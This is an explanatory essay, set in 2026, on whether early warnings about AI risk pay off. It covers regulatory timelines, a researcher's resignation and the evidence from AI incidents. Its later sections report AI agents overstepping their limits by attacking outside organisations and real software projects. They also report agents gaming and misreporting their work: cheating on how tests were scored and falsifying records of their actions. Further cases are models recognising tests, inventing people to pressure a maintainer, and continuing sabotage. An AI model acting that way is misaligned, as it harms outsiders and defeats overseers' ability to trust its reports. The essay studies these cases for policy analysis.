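On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he thought their safety work was inadequate under the pressure to compete, though he did not accuse them of faking it. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to take such a risk.

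The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". The warning came from a researcher few people had heard of, yet it received enormous attention after three years in which, according to the backlash theory, audiences should have been growing tired of such statements. This attention doesn't show that people believed the warning, and some presumably came to jeer.

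Some sceptics gave the familiar reply that AI companies talk of extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon had anticipated this, writing that the danger was "not a marketing stunt". He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Axios contrasted him with researchers who had resigned from other companies, particularly Google, after years of work and presumably with vested shares.

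The reasoning is sound but limited. A salesman might call his product dangerous, but he is unlikely to give up a valuable stake to do so, so the sacrifice makes sincerity more likely. In Coxon's case the evidence is good but imperfect. He had been at Anthropic for only about four months, and he still owned shares in OpenAI, which might also rise in value if investors took his warning as praise for the technology. Fame can also be a reward. Still, it is hard to see why a marketer would begin by calling the company irresponsible.

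Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to compete would lead to. His resignation therefore gave the public reason to believe that he was sincerely worried, but little new evidence about the danger. It should have led people who had doubted insiders' honesty to take their warnings much more seriously, but it gave people who already thought insiders were honest but mistaken little reason to change their minds.

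Colleagues who kept their jobs lent Coxon some support. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act as people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Constantin. Paul Christiano, who used to head safety at the US government's testing centre, also saw a meaningful risk. Hubinger's admission that his own team has no solution is harder to explain as marketing than a company's boasts about dangerous products.

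Hubinger's position also shows the drawback of believing only people who resign. The public would then hear from each insider just once, when they stop learning anything new. Coxon will know less about Anthropic's next model than his former colleagues will.

The episode is an imperfect test of whether early warnings keep their credibility, because the evidence had changed by September. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, and Meta reported a similar case in August, according to ABC News. Some observers pointed out that people had switched off certain safeguards beforehand. Even so, an identical resignation in the summer of 2023 would have reached an audience that had never heard of a model doing this. The YouGov survey that found concern "rising quickly" took place ten days after Coxon's announcement but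 also within a week of Amodei's call for a slowdown, so it can't separate their effects.

Coxon may also have created a new test of the kind that Ó hÉigeartaigh feared. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", and many readers will remember the date better than the word "could". Hubinger's estimate covers the ten years to 2036. If his risk were 10 per cent, spread evenly over that period, about 4 percentage points of it would fall before the end of 2030. Reaching 2031 without a catastrophe would then be consistent with Hubinger's estimate, but a large part of Coxon's audience might conclude that the warning had been wrong.

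## How long institutions take and whether early time is used well

People warn early to give institutions time to prepare, so the value of a warning depends on how much time institutions need and what they do with it. A government that can respond within weeks of clear evidence loses little by waiting, but one that needs five years may have to begin before most people see a reason to.

### From first proposal to working rules

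The table shows the time from the first proposal, or the paper or event that prompted it, to the date the rules began to apply or are due to.

| Case | First warning or proposal | Adoption | Rules in force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | June 1974 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 14 years 6 months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
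| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | May 2024 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU AI Act, AI inside products | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
| California, SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | None | – |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
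| US Congress, FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Not adopted | None | – |
| US executive order on frontier models | April 2026 | June 2026 | August 2026 | Under 4 months |

The EU's AI law entered into force on 1 August 2024, as the law firm Cooley notes, but its duties start in stages. The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and border control, were the core of the original proposal and were due to apply from August 2026. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the EU has now postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into products such as lifts and toys to 2 August 2028. One reason, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was that companies did not yet have the technical standards and guidelines on how to comply.

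The EU postponed its AI rules much faster than it made them. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the delay was published in July 2026. It took effect six days before the old deadline.

Even the parts of the law that started on time barely arrived before they were needed. The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the law and four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It had to negotiate for access to that model and confirmed an agreement with Anthropic only on 1 June, according to PPC Land.

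American states have moved faster. California's SB 53 took a year. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, had spent most of 2024 on an earlier bill, SB 1047, and counting from that bill, the process took 23 months. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in early 2026, according to Amodei.

### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Their warning came before anyone had observed the damage. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but governments did not agree on a treaty until March 1985. That treaty, the Vienna Convention, committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs.

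Two months later, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about a third. Twenty-eight months after that, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required deep cuts in CFCs. Much of the evidence that CFCs had caused the Antarctic hole came out only after the signing.

The long wait before 1985 was partly deliberate. Casper and colleagues list ozone among the disputes in which companies called for more evidence to delay regulation. But researchers and diplomats had also used the time, so when the ozone hole appeared, they already had a theory that could explain it, a treaty to which they could attach limits, and negotiators who knew the subject. Without the 1974 warning, agreeing on limits would probably have taken much longer than 28 months.

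Ozone depletion was an easier problem than AI in several ways. A small number of companies made CFCs, and chemists could develop substitutes. The damage also built up slowly enough that governments could spend two years negotiating after seeing it.

### How long agencies take to write a rule

A law often leaves the details to an agency, which then has to write a rule, ask for comments and answer them. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, includes case studies of 16 rules issued between January 2006 and May 2008. These rules took about four years on average, and the slowest took nearly 14. In a letter about the findings, Towns (2009), then chair of the House oversight committee, gave the averages by agency. The Securities and Exchange Commission took about one year, the Environmental Protection Agency five and a half, and the Food and Drug Administration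 seven.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found that significant rules took a median of only 13 months, and concluded that long delays are a problem at particular agencies. A few very slow rules raise an average much more than a median, which may explain part of the difference. The slowest agency in the study, which regulates workplace safety, finished just four rules in the period studied. They took a decade on average, because the agency expects industry to fight its rules and proceeds very deliberately. An agency regulating frontier developers would also face rich and determined opponents, so its rules may take longer than the median.

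Legislators can skip this stage by putting the duties in the law itself, as California did with SB 53, but they may then need another law to correct a mistake.

### Congress since 2023

Congress had an early warning too. In March 2023, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told a House committee that "we do not have the guardrails in place, the laws that we need". That June, the Center wrote to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, objecting to the off-the-record meetings on AI he was organising for senators. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) call this secrecy a consequential mistake. The meetings led to a policy roadmap in May 2024 but not to a law on frontier AI safety. Open hearings might not have produced such a law either, since the parties and the companies disagreed about what it should contain.

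On 23 July 2026, more than three years after Hickok's testimony, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. The bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to Capitol Releases, the sponsors had reworked an earlier draft over seven weeks. It quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI as saying that such a serious bipartisan bill would have been "a pipe dream" not long before. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and lists no later action.

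In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill. The draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws.

In November the Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress. Giella (2026) reports that Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for the Senate leadership, wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies. In a letter, Senator Hickenlooper complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and asked the next leader to have a plan for regulation on the first day (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

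A new majority may still not enact a law quickly. The FRONTIER Act lapses when this Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the president, who prefers light regulation, could also veto any bill. Hickenlooper expected the Democrats to hold at most 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes if every senator is present, so at least 11 Republicans would have to join the Democrats.

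Congress had the extra time that early warnings are supposed to provide, but spent most of it without agreeing on a bill. Supporters of waiting can say this was predictable, because legislators rarely take on a hard problem until voters or events force them to. Supporters of early warning can answer that the states heard the same warnings and did pass laws.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He had planned to sign a similar draft on 21 May but decided not to because he thought it might hurt American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). So officials had a draft ready little more than six weeks after the announcement.

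The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The head of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

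Other deadlines were shorter. The Treasury had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate their repair, and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 30 days to issue directives to protect civilian government systems. CISA also had to make defensive tools easier to get for organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks.

The order bound the agencies, but developers could decline to take part. It stated that its section on frontier models could not be used to create a mandatory licence or permit. According to Roll Call (2026), the administration had considered compulsory reviews but dropped the idea.

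The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but Anthropic had already released Mythos 5. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

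The order came quickly partly because it asked for so little. A president can give agencies a deadline without a vote in Congress, and companies have less reason to fight a request they can refuse. A quick order can also be a poor one, as the directive against Anthropic's models showed ten days later.

### Whether early work made the order possible

The order created no new agency and provided no funding, so it depended on existing government staff. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought it might build on the voluntary tests that CAISI already ran on new models before release. That testing began under President Biden, after many public warnings in 2023. So when Mythos Preview appeared, the government already had staff who knew how to test unreleased models, and developers were used to submitting them.

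But the order gave the deciding role to the NSA, which has studied how to break into computers for decades, independently of any warnings about AI. Trump could have signed a similar order even if CAISI had never existed. The agencies would then have had 60 days to work out how to do the testing, which would have been difficult but perhaps possible.

For other dangers, early work may matter more. No agency has decades of experience checking whether an AI system is deceiving its developers or could escape their control. If clear evidence of either danger appeared, officials would have to rely almost entirely on whatever small teams already existed.

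The fate of Biden's order also suggests that trained staff may outlast rules. Trump revoked its requirement that developers share test results, but the testing centre survived under a new name. PPC Land describes the June order as a revival of the safety review that Trump had abolished 17 months earlier, though the new version was voluntary. An early rule doesn't help if a later government removes it before the danger arrives, but that government may keep trained staff because it finds its own use for them.

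### How far AI moves in the meantime

The EU took eight months, from March to November 2026, to postpone a deadline. Over the same period, AI models improved sharply on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the test launched in March, people could solve every environment, while the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results quoted in Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb".

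A rise on one test can exaggerate overall progress, because people build new tests around whatever models currently do badly. A model's loss in the first stage of training has less of this problem. METR, an evaluation group, calculated from OpenAI's data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, November 2026). An official's plans based on the earlier pace would have been badly out of date within a year.

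If the length of software task that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months, as the United Nations panel reports, it grows by roughly 20 to 40 per cent in the eight weeks before an executive order. In the 23 months that California took, it grows roughly ten to fifty times. Over an average four-year rule-making it would grow more than a hundredfold, although nobody knows whether the trend will last that long.

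Forecasts differ even more than these rates. In November the AI Futures Project's "Q3.5 Timelines Update" reported that all its authors now thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would more likely than not arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. The Forecasting Research Institute's "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026) gives a median expert date of 2050 for a broader milestone, AI that beats highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. That date assumes the milestone is reached this century, and the institute polled its panel in April and May, before most of the year's results.

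If the AI Futures Project is right, new federal rules will probably come too late. If Congress passed a law in the middle of 2027 and an agency then wrote the rule in 13 months, the Cato Institute's median, the rule would be ready in the summer of 2028. Only laws already in force, voluntary measures and executive orders could make much difference before then. If the panel's median is closer to the truth, even a rule that took ten years would leave more than a decade to spare, and lawmakers could wait for better evidence.

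### Whether early rules are good rules

Starting early helps only if the resulting rules fit the danger when it arrives. The European Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems mainly by intended use, so software that ranks job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. This worked poorly for general-purpose models, because the same model can rank applicants, write poetry or help a hacker. Member states had begun to draft text on the problem before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. But negotiators settled most of the present duties for these models during 2023, after a dispute over resistance from France, Germany and Italy to binding rules for the most capable ones.

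The duties on general-purpose models, which negotiators wrote last, have applied since August 2025, while the high-risk rules from the original draft are still on hold until standards are ready. The EU arguably spent its first two years on the less urgent part, but negotiators could add the new duties within about a year because they already had a bill, a legal basis and staff who understood it. The US Congress started in 2023 with none of these and still has no law, though European governments are also generally more willing to regulate.

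California offers a closer comparison, because the same senator wrote both bills.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Release | Forbidden if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with published safety information |
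| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

Governor Newsom wrote in his veto of SB 1047 that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science", in a passage that Casper and colleagues quote. He also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He then sought advice from a group of experts, who recommended disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection in a June 2025 report. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to reflect those recommendations.

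On one reading, the work on SB 1047 was wasted. It took a year, set companies against the bill's supporters and ended in a veto, and the law that later passed left out the bill's strongest provisions. This reading fits Amodei's objection to early rules, though he counts disclosure laws among the measures meant to "tee up a fast reaction" later.

The later bills support a more favorable view of how the early time was used. SB 53 kept SB 1047's written safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection in altered form, and New York's RAISE Act has the same 72-hour reporting deadline as SB 1047. The FRONTIER Act borrows from SB 53. The bill text published by the Office of Representative Lori Trahan (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. SB 53 uses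 the same figures in nearly the same words. Some ideas that SB 53 dropped have also returned. Amodei now wants outside audits, and both he and the Senate negotiators want the government to be able to block a dangerous model.

Wiener and his opponents did not need a dangerous model to find out which provisions companies would accept, which a governor would veto and which officials could enforce. Amodei's argument that extra time in 2023 had no use therefore does not apply to this kind of drafting. If the danger comes late, the drafted text remains useful, and in the worked model such lasting benefits make an early warning more worthwhile.

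But legislators who reuse earlier text can copy its mistakes too. Biden's order used a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in October 2023. SB 1047 adopted it, and so did SB 53, although Newsom had complained about a focus on the largest models. Anthropic's later disclosure about its Claude models showed that this threshold can miss some of the most capable ones. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring California's technology department to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, but legislators would still have to pass another bill to change them.

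## Whether clear evidence comes in time and moves governments

Waiting is safe only if clear evidence comes before grave harm and people act on it. The worked model used guesses for the chances of these two things, *e* and *k*. Several AI systems did alarming things in public view in 2026, so better guesses are now possible.

### Small failures first

Weak AI systems come before strong ones. If AI systems tend to act against people's wishes, some should do so while they are still bad at it, and people will catch them. A system that meant to seize power would also have to judge when it could win, which is very hard, so the first to try would probably be the most overconfident.

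Suppose 1,000 such systems each need ten years of preparation, and each estimates the time needed with a typical error of two years. The estimates average ten years, but the lowest will usually be about three and a half, so the first attempt will come far too early and fail. With ten systems the lowest estimate is about seven years, and with three it is a little over eight. These figures assume that the systems' errors are independent. A thousand copies of one model might all make the same error and so behave more like a single system. A cautious system might also wait until it was almost certain of winning.

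Small failures have appeared. By July 2026, the evaluation group METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. They involved agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. METR (2026) graded incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what the user intended.

But a small failure can warn people only if someone notices it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases in which its model Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. In August Anthropic found a fourth case in records the search had missed. That case dated from January, so evidence of a model attacking outsiders had been in the company's files for about seven months before anyone saw it. The company then scanned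 roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Testers can also miss rare behaviour by chance. If a model does something harmful once in every 1,000 runs, 43 test runs have only a 4 per cent chance of revealing it. A million runs by customers would produce about 1,000 cases.

### Models that recognise tests

The case against relying on small failures is that a capable system may behave well until people can no longer correct it. If it can work out that they would retrain it or shut it down for acting badly, it has a reason to wait. Nick Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The same problem could arise without any plan. Developers reward good behaviour in situations they have set up, so a model may learn to behave well only in similar situations.

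In either case, passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model would pass a given test 95 per cent of the time. The table shows the probability of danger the tester should assign after the model passes, assuming repeated tests are independent.

| Chance that a dangerous model passes | Belief that it is dangerous after one pass | After three passes |
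|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 1% |
| 60% | 14% | 6% |
| 90% | 19% | 18% |

In the last row, the dangerous model nearly always recognises the test and behaves. Three clean results then tell the tester almost nothing.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into this problem in October. In July, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had attacked real people's software during an AISI test, and AISI replayed the scenario in simulation with several models. AISI (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Attacks in tests would fall under either explanation, so more of the same tests won't settle the disagreement.

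A model's statement that it is in a test is also poor evidence of what it would do elsewhere. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. Its talk of simulation may therefore have worked more like an excuse than a belief. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

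Tests still catch misbehaviour. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI put it through simulated hacking tests with its filters against cyberattacks switched off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Even if it could recognise the tests, it still failed them. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

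### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of its own models. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several ways the rating could be wrong. Models might have stronger hidden abilities or recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

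METR's review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

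This review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it made no cuts, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

The agreement that risk was low is therefore only partly reassuring, because limited capability protects people only until developers build a more capable model. Anthropic would then depend on the methods METR doubted. Someone waiting for evidence before warning may take "low risk" as a reason to keep waiting, but the reviewers were also saying that the evidence might not appear when the risk rose.

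A second review, in November, is an example of evidence coming late. METR, with much more access to private data, examined the risk that AI would speed up AI research beyond people's control. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Readers learned this sixteen weeks after 15 July. The crossing was hard to judge partly because Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had become too easy, so a high score no longer showed how capable a model was. A conditional commitment tied to that threshold might have taken effect months late, or not at all.

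### Mythos Preview as a demonstration

When evidence comes, it has to persuade people who doubted the danger. Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April, did this better than anything else in 2026. Anthropic used it to look for weaknesses in real software and reported those it found to people who could fix them. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that the model "proves beyond doubt" that AI systems now matter to national strategy.

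Sceptics such as Gary Marcus and David Sacks mostly attacked Anthropic's motives, though Sacks still told companies to act. The security specialists who wrote to the government in June objected that Anthropic's models were not uniquely good at finding flaws. That is a fair complaint about the company's advertising, but it also means that other developers' models can do similar things, which makes the danger larger.

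Decisions followed within weeks. Officials questioned company heads and summoned bankers, and in June President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models. Amodei moved from asking for disclosure to asking for compulsory tests.

The evidence was unusually easy to act on because software makers could check the flaws for themselves, governments already have agencies that deal with hacking, and nobody had to judge the model's goals. Evidence about a model's tendencies is harder to use, because officials have no flaw to repair and no obvious agency to call. In one set of tests, AISI put models in the middle of an act of sabotage to see whether they would continue it. Mythos Preview did so 7 per cent of the time, and a later Claude model, Opus 4.7, never did. AISI advised caution about these results, partly because models were getting better at recognising tests.

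### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest warning shot of the year came in July. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks. It intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company unrelated to their assigned tasks. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

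OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spend six days on its premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment, and some risked their own scores to get information for the group. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7 per cent of the records the investigators checked contained falsification, all of it on a small scale.

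There were several reasons to dismiss the incident. OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards, the impossible tasks encouraged cheating, and, as John Thickstun warned, a company may gain from stories about how powerful its AI is. The attack also hurt nobody, as Amodei conceded. These points explain why the agents were able to attack and perhaps why they started looking for shortcuts, but not why hundreds of them joined in something they had recognised as out of bounds.

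The investigation did not cover earlier incidents or OpenAI's own response. The records were so long that the researchers had to give much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information. Wijk and colleagues stood by their conclusions, but admitted that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some judgement calls in the drafting. Some critics thought the terms far too restrictive and wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as air accident investigators. But Platformer pointed out that no law required OpenAI to publish this much.

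The incident changed what companies did. In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The attack also helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. On 15 October, following up on a promise he made in that call, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff equipment, a place to work and nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*).

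Governments did less, and Congress had still not passed a law on unsafe models by early December. A warning shot can lead a company to act within weeks because its head can decide to, but a legislature has to agree on what the incident meant, and that was still in dispute.

### The July test

The third case was a harmful act during a government test. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* found no evidence of real harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

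AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that block cyberattacks. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* concluded that models don't necessarily go rogue on their own, but that people can easily set them up to attack. AISI accepted much of this. Nobody had specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without breaking the rules. But in other runs the agent attacked even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

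Anthropic had earlier been milder about its own incidents, telling Congress in a letter that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". It later withdrew that statement, according to a list of criticisms reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the letter better. The excuse was somewhat plausible for those incidents, because testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but it would have been much weaker for the July test. Still, the letter shows how a developer can make evidence less persuasive while legislators are considering it.

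AISI changed its own practice at once. It now requires staff to justify giving agents internet access, and it began to build live monitoring and to check past tests for similar behaviour. These are sensible changes to how AISI runs its tests, but they don't stop a developer from releasing a model.

### Counting on a warning shot

Some people who expect AI to be dangerous hope that a small disaster will convince skeptics. Others, particularly campaigners for a pause, think this hope is callous and mistaken. They are trying to prevent disasters, so they don't want to depend on one. They also think people will see a disaster as a warning only if they already have an explanation that fits it.

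Suppose an AI system that controls hospital equipment decides that the sickest patients would be better off dead, and kills several thousand of them. The first hospital blames a power failure, the second a faulty software update. Lawyers protect their clients, a bereaved family suspects murder, and commentators complain about old equipment. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest or accepted another explanation, and the next such event seems less shocking. If a warning shot could be missed in this way, campaigners should explain the danger to people now, using existing evidence, just as they would if they expected no warning shot at all.

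The best reply is that people sometimes react strongly to limited harm. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades, and the Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power in many countries. If AI systems often turn on people, there will also be more than one incident. The public might explain away the first or second, but a series of growing attacks would be harder to dismiss. Accidents also help engineers by showing in detail how a real system failed. This is partly why METR calls for companies to log incidents and investigate the worst ones.

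Both sides have a point, but their examples differ in how visible the cause is. Everyone could see at once what had happened on 11 September, whereas the cause in the hospital story stays hidden for months. The ozone hole falls in between, because its cause was not visible but people knew what to look for from a theory chemists had published eleven years earlier. An early warning can therefore raise *k*, the chance that people heed later evidence, even if nobody acts on the warning when it appears. The worked model does not include this benefit. The benefit is also smaller if the warning was so extravagant that people link the later evidence with someone already discredited, as one would expect from the Lemoine effect.

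The record of 2026 fits neither side perfectly. Some people responded to the incidents, but the incidents did not automatically lead to protective action. Much of the reaction came from people such as Amodei who already had a theory of how AI might escape control, roughly as the campaigners predicted.

### Staged demonstrations

People who don't want to wait for an accident can stage a demonstration of the danger, but a bad one can mislead. "Lessons from a Chimp" (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI, compares research on AI scheming (the covert pursuit of aims that people did not intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers reported that chimpanzees could form sentences in sign language. One of them, Herbert Terrace, studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that it had mostly been copying its teachers.

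Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in some of the work on AI. The researchers rely on striking anecdotes, describe models as if they had human motives, and often lack a clear theory or a control condition that would show what the model does when the supposed motive is absent. A model that blackmails a fictional executive might be trying to avoid shutdown, or it might be continuing a story in which blackmail is the one obvious next move.

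If a researcher publicises such a result as proof that AI will fight to survive, and a better experiment then shows that the prompt's wording caused it, the researcher has raised a false alarm. That may do more damage than a mistaken forecast, because the audience thought it was seeing evidence. Sceptics would also have good reason to distrust the next demonstration, even if it is sound.

The remedy is better experiments, such as AISI's October work. The researchers tested whether Mythos 5 had attacked in July because it thought the scenario was a game. They replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. The attack rate did not fall. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The replays were also simulations, so they can't fully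 show what the model would do elsewhere, but they make it harder to dismiss the July attack as a response to a game. They also took nearly three months, and by then much of the public had presumably made up its mind about the incident.

### Which dangers have given clear evidence

The clearest evidence of AI danger so far concerns cyberattacks. Several organisations have seen models find or exploit real weaknesses, and people who distrust AI companies have acted on the evidence.

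The evidence on loss of control is weaker than the headlines of July suggested, though much stronger than it was in 2023. Agents from more than one developer have attacked outsiders without being told to, deceived people and tried to hide what they had done. But they did so during hacking tests with safeguards reduced or off, and they were trying to finish a task or cheat at it. None tried to stay free of human control permanently. AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that an AI system would seize power.

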